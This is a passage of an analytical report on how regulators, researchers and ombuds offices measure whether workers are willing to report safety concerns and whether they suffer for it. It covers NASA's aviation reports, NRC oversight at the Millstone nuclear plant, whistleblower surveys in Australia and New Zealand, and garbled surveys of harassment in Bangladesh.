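NASA warns that its aviation reports are not a representative sample, so they can give only a minimum count. If the reports are accurate and describe 500 separate events, at least 500 took place, but the true number could be 600 or 50,000. NASA recommends using the reports to learn why things go wrong, alongside statistics and monitoring that measure how often they do.

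The number of reports can give the wrong impression of which problem is more common. Suppose pilots fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times in a year and report half of these events, because they could face a penalty. They also encounter a confusing runway sign 5,000 times but report only 4% of the encounters. NASA would receive 500 reports about altitude and 200 about signs, although the sign problem was five times as common. The public database is even more selective, because it includes fewer than 20% of reports.

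Fifty years of trust may persuade pilots to report a larger share of events, but NASA still can't work out the total without knowing that share, and it has no record of the events that nobody reports. The share can also change. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, points out that many airlines now monitor flight data automatically and encourage pilots to explain any alert to the airline, which may affect what they send to NASA. On railroads, automatic train control has made managers aware of speeding that only the crew would once have known about.

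NASA used a telephone survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, to try to measure how often events happen. The survey asked pilots about specific events, whether or not they had reported them.

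## The Millstone nuclear plant and its outside overseer

Interviewers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut asked workers directly whether they would report a safety problem. The owner needed good answers to restart its reactors, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, had made the treatment of workers who raise concerns part of its restart decision.

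Millstone's workers had been complaining to the NRC in large numbers since the late 1980s about unsafe operation and retaliation. NRC records describe one employee with concerns about spent fuel. He wrote to a manager that the company's answers did not satisfy him and that he might go to the NRC. After concluding that a company task force was not addressing his concerns, he took them to the plant's internal programme and to the NRC.

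NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) cites company studies going back to 1991 in which the owner, Northeast Utilities, found that managers did not fix the problems they identified and tended to punish employees who raised concerns. Between November 1995 and March 1996 the company shut down all three reactors, one for refuelling and two because of faults in safety equipment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), investigators found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation. The NRC imposed a fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time, and the owner nearly went bankrupt paying for repairs while the reactors brought in no income.

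### How the NRC chose an overseer

Millstone already had a speak-up intermediary, an employee concerns programme, but the company had found it ineffective in its own review. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent organisation to oversee it. The oversight would last until the company showed the NRC through its performance that it had corrected the original problems.

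No one who had worked on the activities under review could join the overseer's team. The team would have free access to the site. It would report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter, so the company could not ask for changes before the regulator saw a report. The company also had to respond to every recommendation.

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included a wrongful-dismissal lawyer and people who had worked on similar problems at other nuclear plants. To vet the firm, the NRC's staff interviewed each team member by telephone and had both companies certify under oath that the consultants were financially independent (Callan, *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, 1998). The NRC gave conditional approval in April 1997 and final approval in August.

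Little Harbor still worked under contract to Northeast Utilities, the company it was judging. To reduce the temptation to write flattering reports, the contract barred Little Harbor from any other work for the company until 12 months after the oversight order ended, according to Travers's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999).

The NRC also checked the overseer's work. In the winter of 1997/98, its evaluators found that Little Harbor had not been formally tracking the company's responses to its recommendations, and that its first quarterly report did little more than refer readers to slides from meetings. The next report was much fuller. By April 1998, Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. It had fully accepted the company's responses to 43 of them, accepted the responses to another 24 but wanted to monitor the results, and was still evaluating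 the responses to 40. The company had not yet answered the other four.

### The criteria for restart

Little Harbor criticised the company's first plan for having no clear criteria for success. The company then set four criteria, and Little Harbor assessed them using its own list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It graded each attribute and criterion from red (significant weakness) through three shades of yellow to green (world class). Any grade below the middle yellow was unacceptable for restart.

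The table shows the main evidence for each criterion. The figures come from Callan and from NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999), a transcript of a meeting where the company presented its results to the NRC's five commissioners.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are willing to raise concerns | Little Harbor's interviews, staff surveys, numbers of concerns | 89% would take a concern to their managers (late 1998) |
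| Managers resolve the issues employees raise | Staff surveys, reviews of how the plant fixed problems | 91% said the plant followed up safety concerns promptly (December 1998) |
| The concerns programme is effective | Case files, time to resolve concerns, feedback from users | Average time fell from over 50 days to under 32 during 1998; 88% would use it again in early 1998, about 83% by January 1999 |
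| Managers find and fix groups where people cannot raise or resolve issues | List of problem areas, investigations of alleged retaliation | 47 of 54 problem areas resolved by January 1999 |

Little Harbor set its grades by weighing interviews, investigations and programme reviews, so the threshold was a matter of judgement. Some other requirements were more definite. The NRC's staff wanted every case in the concerns programme that needed fixing before restart to be closed. A panel of Millstone employees that monitored the programme also had to approve.

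Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group and department. It asked whether they would raise concerns and whether they trusted the plant to handle those concerns properly. Frightened workers may be more candid with an outsider than in their employer's survey, so these interviews were probably the best evidence about willingness to report. The NRC relied heavily on the interviews. Its staff told the commissioners that they had spoken to some employees themselves, but too few to draw statistical conclusions.

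The company also asked staff to rate their managers from 1 to 8, and gave any manager who scored below 4 help to improve. The average rating rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997. Most of the improvement came before Little Harbor had finished its first interviews. The company had brought in new leaders by then, and they may have contributed more to the improvement than the overseer did.

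NRC evaluators read 18 of the programme's case files. They found the investigations unbiased and the conclusions well supported, although the programme had closed one case too early. In two of the cases, they confirmed that the company had made the fix it described, so only those two provide direct evidence that reporting led to repairs.

The company aimed to resolve concerns in 30 days on average. It had no useful benchmark because other plants received far fewer concerns. The NRC's staff thought the investigations were getting better as well as faster.

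### Concerns taken to the plant and to the regulator

The NRC knew how many concerns went to Millstone's programme and how many came to the regulator, so the two numbers can be compared. The English guardian figures do not allow this comparison.

| Period | Concerns to the plant's programme | Allegations to the NRC | Internal concerns per NRC allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 1.4 |
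| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 2.7 |
| January and February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 4.7 |

Callan concluded that employees did not seem unwilling to take concerns to the company. The figures partly support this. In both 1996 and 1997, the company substantiated about 55% of the concerns it received, which suggests that the extra concerns in 1997 were not mostly trivial.

The ratio is weaker evidence that workers had stopped distrusting the company. Between 1996 and 1997 it doubled only because internal concerns rose, while as many people as before went to the regulator. The company had also expanded its programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25 by April 1998, and trained employees to use it. Little Harbor encouraged anyone who approached it to try their managers first, then the programme, and the NRC only if necessary, so some of the change in the ratio resulted from the overseer's advice.

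Fear can raise the ratio too. If 40 workers go to a plant's programme and 20 to the regulator, the ratio is 2. If managers then frighten half of the 20 into silence, the ratio rises to 4. The ratio also leaves out concerns that workers raise only with a manager.

### Conflicting signals

In 1996 an NRC review group treated an average of 42 allegations a year as a sign that the company's own programmes were failing. In 1997 the NRC received 74 allegations about Millstone, more than for any other nuclear plant in the country. But the staff decided that this number alone did not indicate a poor environment, because managers had been urging people to speak up and other plants had continued to produce many allegations while they were recovering.

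That explanation is reasonable, but when allegations fell in late 1998, the staff cited the fall as evidence that the improvement had lasted. They did not hold either the high count or the later drop against the company. The count itself added little, because the staff had interviews and surveys to support their interpretation both times.

The number of problem areas was even less informative. It fell from 33 in mid-1997 to 9 in March 1998, partly because the company had stopped listing groups whose problems it caught early. The NRC's staff accepted the new policy but warned that the number might no longer be a useful indicator.

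New cases of possible retaliation also arose after the order. In the summer of 1997 the company disciplined people connected with its training department, which led to allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated both incidents.

The company responded by setting up a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary action before it happened. The board handled more than 734 cases in 1998. In January 1999, for example, managers had not followed their own process for choosing which contract workers to dismiss, so the board sent the list back. The NRC's staff saw the company's response to such incidents as a sign that it was willing to admit mistakes. Judging the company by its response may be fairer than expecting no incidents, but the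 two contractors had still been through the experience the order was meant to prevent.

At the January 1999 meeting, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, said a rise in requests to the programme for confidentiality seemed to "fly in the face" of other results, including surveys that showed high trust. The company was cutting its management posts from about 126 to 58, and one executive suggested that people who had lost out in the cuts wanted privacy. Another said people were moving from anonymous to confidential reports, which meant they trusted the programme with their names.

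Both explanations are plausible. The reorganisation had produced only about nine concerns in December, so a few people could have caused the increase. Asking them why they wanted confidentiality would have been more reliable than either executive's guess.

### Restart and the end of oversight

In April 1998 Little Harbor found the company acceptable on all four criteria. The commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3 that June, on condition that oversight continued. By November Little Harbor was ready to support ending the order. Its president, John Beck, told the commissioners that one test had been whether the overseer still made a difference, and that it no longer did.

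At the meeting, Jackson acknowledged that some critics had accused the NRC of trying to whitewash the harassment of employees. The agency's inspector general had just issued a report on how NRC staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone. *Statement of David Lochbaum*, presented to the US Senate on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited that report.

Billie Garde, a member of Little Harbor's team, had criticised the NRC's handling of retaliation complaints for years. She strongly supported the 1996 order but said the agency was still too slow to investigate such complaints, and that workers left waiting too long would go to Congress or the press. She also said Millstone's workers had not fully regained their trust in the company. The NRC commissioners later told their staff to find ways to process retaliation complaints faster.

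Jackson objected that the staff had relied on Little Harbor and the company for much of their evidence. She wanted them to inspect the treatment of workers as rigorously as they inspected engineering. The NRC had sent a contractor to the site about every three weeks, but his contract had ended in December and his reports were not public.

Four commissioners voted to lift the order, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Jackson dissented in part. She accepted that Millstone had improved, but the staff had described its programmes as fragile, and the company was still reorganising. She wanted to legally require outside audits until the reorganisation was over and the NRC had decided whether to restart Unit 2. The majority relied on the company's promise to continue the audits voluntarily.

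The NRC (1999) announced the end of the order on 11 March. Its commissioners approved Unit 2's restart in April, and the reactor began powering up in May, according to NEAC, Connecticut's nuclear advisory council.

The company planned to keep Little Harbor on for quarterly assessments, which meant dropping the contract's ban on further work. Some local residents had asked for Little Harbor to stay, and the firm insisted on giving its reports to the company, the public and the NRC at the same time. But the company would now decide whether to keep paying its assessor, the conflict of interest the ban was meant to prevent.

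### Whether the plant became safer

The evidence about Millstone's workforce is much stronger than the evidence about safety. In both 1997 and 1998, staff filed more than 10,000 reports of faults and other problems through the plant's ordinary system. Managers took the high total as a sign that people were reporting even minor problems. But when Jackson asked about the most serious category, the company said those reports had increased both in number and as a share of the total. Report counts like these cannot show whether the plant itself was getting worse.

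Unit 3 ran without significant events in its first six months, but the company's chief nuclear officer said its performance did not meet company standards. Operators had handled disturbances at the plant well but had faced too many of them, partly because of a backlog of repairs to equipment that was not safety-related.

Even a clear improvement in safety would have been hard to credit to the overseer, because the company also replaced many of its leaders, retrained its supervisors and corrected design faults in the same period. No similar plant went through all of that without an overseer, so there is nothing to compare Millstone with. The overseer, Little Harbor, did identify weaknesses that the company then fixed, which is good evidence that it improved the concerns programme.

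### How the NRC judges willingness to report today

The NRC now uses allegation counts to decide which plants to examine more closely. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts allegations from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources, whom the NRC assumes to be workers. It then compares each plant's count with the median, which was three.

| Type of site | Threshold for closer review | Allegations needed in 2024 |
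|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | More than 2.25 times the median | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | More than 3 times the median | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | More than 4.5 times the median | 14 |

Two plants exceeded their thresholds in 2024. Allegations at Saint Lucie in Florida rose from 4 to 20. Inspectors interviewed 12 people there from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to use the employee concerns programme. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers. The team blamed this on the behaviour of senior management.

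At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11. Inspectors questioned 179 people there and judged the environment adequate. Allegations had risen steeply at both plants, and only the interviews showed the difference between them. The Saint Lucie result also depended on which department the inspectors visited.

The NRC still compares its own records with those of a plant's internal programme. Saint Lucie's programme reported no discrimination concerns, while the NRC received six, three times as many as the year before. The NRC closed all six without substantiating them. But the contrast suggests that workers with such complaints preferred to take them outside the plant, which fits their hesitation about using the programme.

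A threshold based on the median can't detect a rise in allegations that affects all plants equally. If allegations doubled at every plant, the thresholds would double too, and the same plants would stand out. Counts also depend on how much work is going on. The new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had 38 allegations in 2021, when contractors were still building them, and 4 in 2024. A plant where everyone is too frightened to call the NRC would not exceed the threshold. The NRC partly makes up for this by interviewing workers during its routine inspections.

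The NRC uses the term "chilling effect" when something makes workers think their employer is discouraging safety concerns. If the problem affects a whole group and the company needs to correct it, the agency typically sends a chilling-effect letter to make sure it does. The agency sent none in 2024, although it had confirmed a chilling effect in Saint Lucie's operations department. Inspectors instead reviewed the plant's corrective actions that December, and found no new problems when they interviewed 29 people the following March. Measuring the industry's health by the number of letters would therefore have missed the problem at Saint Lucie.

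The number of confirmed retaliation cases is an equally poor guide. Before investigating, the NRC requires a worker to give facts suggesting that the employer knew about the concern and punished them at least partly because of it. In 2024, 41% of discrimination concerns about reactors met this test. By April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any concern from that year, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among closed complaints that had met the test, workers withdrew 83% before the NRC reached a conclusion. The NRC also offers mediation and does not investigate if the parties settle. A worker could therefore suffer retaliation and receive compensation without being counted as a confirmed case.

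The NRC received only one to four allegations a year from Millstone workers from 2020 to 2024, and its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists one allegation about the plant still open in June 2026. The chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, which now owns the plant, said that employees did not fear coming forward, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). The low counts are consistent with that claim, but new interviews like Little Harbor's would be better evidence.

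## Measuring detriment through surveys in Australia and Bangladesh

The NRC learned more about fear at nuclear plants by interviewing workers than by counting confirmed cases of retaliation. Measuring harm is even harder for an intermediary that relies on victims to come back and report it. English guardians, for example, count harm that occurs after a case has closed only if the reporter returns to tell them. The people who suffer most may not return, because they may have left the organisation or may blame the office for exposing them. Reporters may also be unsure why they were treated badly. A nurse whose colleagues stop inviting her to meetings, for instance, may not know whether her report was the reason.

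A survey of the whole workforce avoids some of these problems. It reaches people who took a concern to their manager and never met the intermediary, and researchers can use it to ask about events long after a case has closed.

### The Australian surveys

Whistling While They Work, a project led by A. J. Brown of Griffith University, is one of the largest studies of what happens to people who report wrongdoing. It began in 2005 with government agencies, and the book *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* reports its first results. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown 2019) reports on a second round, which added businesses and non-profit organisations. In that round, 17,778 people at 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, 36 of them public bodies, answered the questionnaire in 2017 and 2018.

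The researchers used survey answers rather than case files to identify people who had reported wrongdoing. They asked all respondents whether they had seen wrongdoing at their current or a previous organisation, and 7,326 (41%) said they had. Of these, 5,055 had raised a concern about the most serious wrongdoing they saw. Separately, 3,604 managers and governance staff described the most serious case they knew of in which somebody else had raised a concern. Governance staff work in areas such as compliance, audit, human resources and employee support.

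Among the reporters, 42% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for speaking up, but 82.4% had experienced at least one bad consequence. Of all reporters, 81.6% had informal consequences, such as stress, isolation or a drop in work performance, and 48.8% had formal ones, such as a negative appraisal, a move to worse duties or dismissal.

The share of reporters who suffered is therefore 42%, 49% or 82%, depending on the question. The 82% includes stress from the wrongdoing itself, which need not have been a punishment for reporting. The 49% could include poor appraisals that had nothing to do with the report. Brown argues that organisations should try to prevent informal harm too, because stress and isolation can end a career even if nobody intended a reprisal. That is a good reason to measure it, but readers can learn very little from a single "detriment rate" unless the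 intermediary also publishes the question behind it.

Many of these reporters were already in a dispute at work. About 81% of their concerns involved a workplace grievance, alone or mixed with a matter of public interest such as fraud. An employee who complains about a bullying manager and continues to be bullied may reasonably say she was treated badly, although the bullying did not start because of her complaint.

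Managers and governance staff gave a rosier account than reporters.

| | Reporters | Managers and governance staff |
|---|---|---|
| Management or colleagues treated the reporter badly | 42% | 34% |
| The organisation found wrongdoing and dealt with at least part of it | 37% (ordinary employees only) | 56% |
| The concern led to positive changes | 41% (ordinary employees only) | 63% |
| Someone assessed the risks to the reporter | 8% | 29% of managers, 20% of governance staff |

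The two groups did not describe the same cases, so the gap between 42% and 34% does not measure how far they disagree. The 34% is more telling, because managers and governance staff had little reason to exaggerate mistreatment in their own organisation but still saw it in a third of the cases they described. That makes it hard to dismiss the reporters' accounts as mere resentment.

The answers about risk assessment also show that an organisation's description of itself can be unreliable. All 36 organisations that supplied information on this said they assessed the risks to people who report, and 26 said they did so as soon as someone raised a concern. Reporters might not notice such an assessment, but most of the managers and governance staff did not know of one either.

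Mistreatment is probably more common across all employers than the survey found. Brown thinks the sample consisted mostly of organisations that already had a strong interest in whistleblowing, partly because about 70% of the people who saw wrongdoing reported it, compared with roughly half in most studies. The survey also missed many people who had lost their jobs, because someone who had been dismissed could take part only after finding work at another of the 46 organisations. Three-quarters of the people who reported wrongdoing still worked where they had reported it, so they had not been dismissed for it.

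### What went with better treatment

In a statistical analysis of how management treated reporters, bad treatment was most strongly associated with accusing a more senior wrongdoer, followed by how many people knew who had reported. Managers and governance staff also saw mistreatment in 54% of cases that mixed a personal grievance with a public-interest concern. The factors in the analysis together explained only about a quarter of the variation in treatment.

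The survey asked people to rate treatment from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). Reporters rated their treatment by management at 3.15 on average when nobody knew who had reported, and at 1.97 when their identity was widely known. The first figure is close to neutral, as expected if managers did not know whom to punish. Managers and governance staff gave higher ratings, but theirs fell more steeply, from 4.01 to 2.27.

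Early risk assessment was also associated with better treatment. Reporters gave management an average score of 2.5 if nobody had assessed the risks to them, 2.8 if someone did so only after trouble began, and 3.8 if someone did so at the start. Brown concludes that considering early what could go wrong makes a crucial difference. Early assessment may well help, but organisations that do it are probably more careful in other ways, and reporters whom managers treated well are more likely to have heard that there was an assessment.

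Dennis Gentilin's case shows that how well someone fares after reporting can depend heavily on whether the people involved in the misconduct stay. He reported his colleagues on the currency options desk at National Australia Bank for misstating their results, and the losses turned out to be $360 million. He stayed at the bank for another 12 years. Gentilin credits his leaders' support but also luck, because everyone associated with the misconduct resigned or was dismissed and he never had to work with them again.

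Brown compared the written policies of 38 organisations with what reporters, managers and governance staff said about how reporters fared. Reporters at organisations with more sophisticated support policies tended to receive less support and suffer more repercussions. Some evidence suggested that a strong policy helped where staff had little confidence in the organisation. One senior person at each organisation described its policies, so the comparison may partly reflect how optimistic those people were.

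Support and fair investigations were more common where respondents said that their work area rewarded ethical behaviour, that they knew how the whistleblowing process worked, and that the organisation took reports seriously. Cause and effect could run in either direction, because someone whose report went well has good reason to say that the organisation takes reports seriously.

The survey provides less evidence about speak-up intermediaries themselves, because few people in the data had experienced the kind of help a good intermediary could give. Reporters got most of their support from colleagues and their own managers, who may be the people they are accusing, and little from a designated support person. Brown sees this as a gap that organisations should fill.

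### Later figures from Australia and New Zealand

Griffith University announced after the project's first round that 22% of public sector whistleblowers had been treated badly, compared with the later 42%. Differences in the samples and questions probably account for much of the gap. *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, from IBAC, the anti-corruption commission in the state of Victoria, says that mistreatment in the public sector appears to have changed little in the decade between the two rounds.

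Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021), a later analysis of more than 1,300 cases in 33 organisations, looked at what happened to whistleblowers after they suffered. It focused on those whose own managers or governance staff thought they were right and deserved support. More than half of those who suffered serious repercussions got no remedy. Only 6% received compensation, rising to just 8% among those who lost their jobs. An intermediary could therefore record every case of detriment accurately and still leave most victims without a remedy.

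Companies' own records show much less mistreatment than these surveys. Of the 75 Australian companies in ASIC's data that received at least one disclosure qualifying for legal protection, 51 had no report of a whistleblower being mistreated. Some of the 51 received very few disclosures, so they may have had no mistreatment to record. But if their whistleblowers were mistreated about as often as those in Brown's survey, many who were mistreated never told the company.

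New Zealand has newer figures, from a survey that did not go through employers, so it could reach people who had lost their jobs. Ombudsman New Zealand's *Protected disclosure survey report* (2026) covers 1,018 people who answered online in April 2026. Of these, 245 had at some time witnessed serious wrongdoing at work, and 87 of those 245 said they had made a protected disclosure, New Zealand's legal term for whistleblowing. Of the 87, 56% had problems as a result.

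The survey then asked the 48 people with problems what had happened to them. More than half (55%) said they were treated differently from other staff, 40% reported bullying or harassment, 29% had lost their job and 21% had been demoted. The 29% who had lost their job were about 14 people, or 16% of those who made a disclosure, and the question covered their whole working lives. Waatea News' *Whistleblowers Paying the Price as Ombudsman Survey Exposes Workplace Retaliation* instead gave the job-loss figure as around a third of people who reported serious wrongdoing last year.

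Even the 16% is a rough estimate. It is based on 87 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Only 30% of all respondents had heard of the law on protected disclosures, so some of the 87 may have been describing an ordinary complaint to their manager.

Retaliation rates also depend on where researchers look for people who have reported wrongdoing. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found retaliation in 57–67% of them, with the range reflecting cases where the facts were unclear. Beri and Baker warn that their sample leans towards famous cases. Such lists are unlikely to include whistleblowers whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem.

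### Why few complaints can mean effective threats

Frightened people may not tell the truth in staff surveys or to intermediaries. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) uses game theory to analyze what happens when a wrongdoer can threaten the only person who might report.

Suppose a supervisor threatens to punish a worker if head office ever investigates. If head office investigates only after a complaint, the supervisor can infer from any investigation that the worker complained. The worker then knows they will be punished if, and only if, they complain. They stay silent, so the supervisor never has to carry out the threat. Head office sees no complaints and no retaliation, just as it would if the supervisor had done nothing wrong.

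Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an organisation that responds too readily to complaints can stop workers from complaining at all. It does better if its actions reveal less about who complained, for example because it also investigates some teams that nobody has complained about. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that a worker will complain. If head office investigates after every complaint and also 20% of the time when there is none, an investigation raises the supervisor's estimate to 36%, rather than the 100% it would reach if head office investigated only after complaints. A supervisor who punishes the worker after every investigation will then often punish someone who said nothing, so the worker has less to lose by complaining.

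Many workplaces have few complaints because little is wrong, and none of this means that intimidation is usually the reason. But an intermediary cannot assume that a workplace is safe because nobody has complained. It may also put people at risk if it acts visibly on every concern and does nothing between concerns.

### How a garbled survey works

The same idea can protect people who answer a survey. In a garbled survey, a computer changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them, and leaves every "yes" unchanged. Because any recorded "yes" may originally have been a "no", it doesn't prove that the person answered "yes".

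Researchers can still work out how many people meant to say yes. Let p be the share who answer yes, g the share of "no" answers that the computer switches, and r the share recorded as yes. The recorded answers consist of the real yeses plus the switched noes:

r = p + g(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives:

p = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 1,000 workers take the survey, 50 of them answer yes, and g is 0.2. The computer switches 20% of the other 950 answers, or 190, to yes. The record then shows 240 yeses, so r is 0.24, and the formula gives (0.24 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.05, the correct 5%.

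This protects workers only partially. If the records leaked, a manager would know that 50 of the 240 recorded yeses were genuine, so each worker with a recorded yes would have about a 21% chance of having actually answered yes. That is higher than the 5% chance for a worker picked at random, but far from proof. Raising g would protect workers better but make the estimate less precise.

An older method, from 1965, leaves the randomising to the respondent. A worker rolls a die in private, says yes if it shows one or two, and otherwise tells the truth. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say no. If many people do this, the formula no longer works, and the few who say yes are less protected. When a computer switches the answers, there are always some false yeses, which protect the workers who truthfully say yes. However, workers have to trust that the computer does what the researchers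 said it would.

### The Bangladesh experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tried this at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees. Its senior managers wanted to hear more from workers and let the researchers survey two of its plants. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute reached 2,245 workers by phone outside working hours. The analysis uses 2,143 of them and excludes the rest, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for recording answers.

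Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They read out a list of examples for each, and workers could say yes without specifying which had happened. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or a garbled one with g at 20%. Before the garbled questions, interviewers explained that the system would record every "yes" correctly but would sometimes change a "no" to a "yes", so nobody who said yes would be the only one recorded as saying it.

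The experiment also tested two other ways of making workers feel safer. Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies first, and some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. The table shows the effect of garbling compared with the standard survey, which used direct questions and neither of the other measures.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Standard survey | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
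|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are large because very few workers reported either when asked directly. The absolute increases are similar for all three behaviours. They are unlikely to be due to chance, although each has a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way. Neither chatting nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect on its own.

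Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, the difference must come from the way they asked, but confusion about the procedure or the reassuring tone of the explanation could have caused it instead of the garbling itself. About 9% of workers got at least one of two questions about the procedure wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues recalculated the results as if all these workers had said no, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. To check the effect of tone, the interviewers then asked everyone directly about another sensitive matter, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just had the garbled questions were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that they understood which answers the garbling protected.

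The experiment cannot show that the higher figures are correct, because nobody had an independent record of the harassment. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers do not invent harassment, which is plausible where admitting to having been harassed carries a stigma. If some workers used the survey's cover to accuse a supervisor falsely, the formula would count them as victims.

The results also suggest how much harassment the firm's own channels missed. Some of the workers who reported harassment when asked directly said they had also told the firm. From their answers, Boudreau and colleagues calculate that the firm would have learned of threats against 3.7% of workers, physical harassment of about 1% and sexual harassment of 1.9%. The corresponding estimates from the garbled surveys were 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%. On these numbers, the internal channels picked up roughly a quarter of the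 threats and sexual harassment, and a sixth of the physical harassment. The calculation assumes that workers who would admit to harassment only under garbling had not told the firm either. The researchers could not check this, because a follow-up question would have revealed who had really said yes.

That is a serious drawback for an intermediary, because a garbled survey can show that a plant has a problem, but nobody can use it to find and help a victim.

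Boudreau and colleagues also estimated how harassment was spread across 112 production teams. In 40% of teams, at least one surveyed worker had been sexually harassed, so the firm could not have solved the problem by dismissing a few supervisors. Where there was one victim, the chance of finding a second was only 8%, so the researchers warn that a rule requiring several complainants would miss most cases. The warning is sensible, but victims may be less isolated than the 8% suggests. The estimate is based on about seven workers per team, while teams averaged 53 people, so it could easily have missed other victims.

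The experiment covered harassment in general at one company, not whether workers had suffered for raising a concern. The method should carry over to that question, since people whom managers have already punished have an obvious reason to fear a leak, but it would need many respondents.

### Limits in small workforces

Garbling adds noise, which matters little with thousands of workers but a great deal with a few hundred. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is:

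√(r(1 − r) / n) / (1 − g)

Here n is the number of respondents. If n is 300, g is 0.2 and the true rate is 5%, then r is 0.24 and the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 6 points. A company with that true rate could not tell from one survey whether its rate was zero or 11%.

Direct questions would give an interval of about plus or minus 2.5 points if everyone answered truthfully. A garbled survey would need six times as many people, or 1,800, to match that. But people may lie when asked directly, and in Bangladesh direct questions would have given a precise estimate that was far too low.

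Boudreau and colleagues reduced the noise by fixing the number of answers to switch in advance. The system recorded a "yes" for two out of every ten workers, whatever those workers said. With 300 respondents, that would mean exactly 60 automatic yeses, and the margin of error would fall from 6 points to a little under 3. However, this method protects workers less. If a manager knows that exactly two yeses in a team of ten were automatic and sees three, at least one worker must really have said yes.

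Detriment is harder to measure than harassment because only people who have raised a concern can suffer for it. If 40 people at a company raised concerns last year and 20% of them suffered for it, a garbled survey of those 40 would have a margin of error of about 19 points, making it almost useless. For a group that small, it is better to have someone they trust ask each of them directly.

Even honest answers from a small group leave the true rate of harm very uncertain. If an intermediary follows up all ten people who used it in a year and finds that none has suffered, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, using the usual 95% standard. At a 26% risk, the chance of all ten escaping harm would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. When n people have reported and none has suffered, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

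| Reporters followed up, none harmed | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

Changes over time are just as hard to detect. With 40 reporters in each year, even a fall in detriment from 40% of reporters to 20% would only just stand out from chance. An office can combine several years of data to get a larger sample, but it then has to wait several years to find out whether a new policy worked.

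These limits also assume that the office reaches everyone. If two of the ten reporters have left and do not answer, finding no cases among the other eight is compatible with a rate of up to 31%, and the two who left may be the ones who suffered detriment.

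## Ombuds offices that keep few records

To find out whether people have suffered a year after reporting a concern, an evaluator needs to know who they were. Ombuds offices try not to keep that information. They also avoid acting as a formal channel, so they usually have no investigation files or findings to check.

### What an ombuds may keep

The International Ombuds Association's *Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* attributes the rule against permanent records of confidential information to standards that the profession updated in 2022. The older standards, issued when the body was called the International Ombudsman Association, are more detailed. Ombuds could hold notes, phone messages and appointment calendars, but had to protect them from managers and have a standard practice for destroying them. They could not keep identifying records on the organisation's behalf, but could produce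 statistics that protected confidentiality. The association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) shows that the drafters of the new version remained similarly cautious about sharing general information. They also wanted ombuds to help organisations by identifying systemic problems, which is hard to do without some data.

According to MIT Sloan's *Ideas about Vulnerabilities and Safeguarding Data* (2026), some ombuds have been removing names, email addresses and phone numbers from their records. They worry that someone will read papers on a desk, get into a computer or obtain files with a subpoena, a legal order to hand them over. Keeping a database offline protects it from interception but not from a subpoena.

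An evaluator has no case files comparable to those the NRC's evaluators read at Millstone. The missing records also make the prior-warning rate look too low. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents, and staff had warned someone about four of them but told only the ombuds about two of those four. The true rate is 40%, but the company's records show 20%. Because telling an ombuds does not put the employer on notice, the company could also say that nobody had formally warned it about those two.

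### Cases at five United Nations agencies

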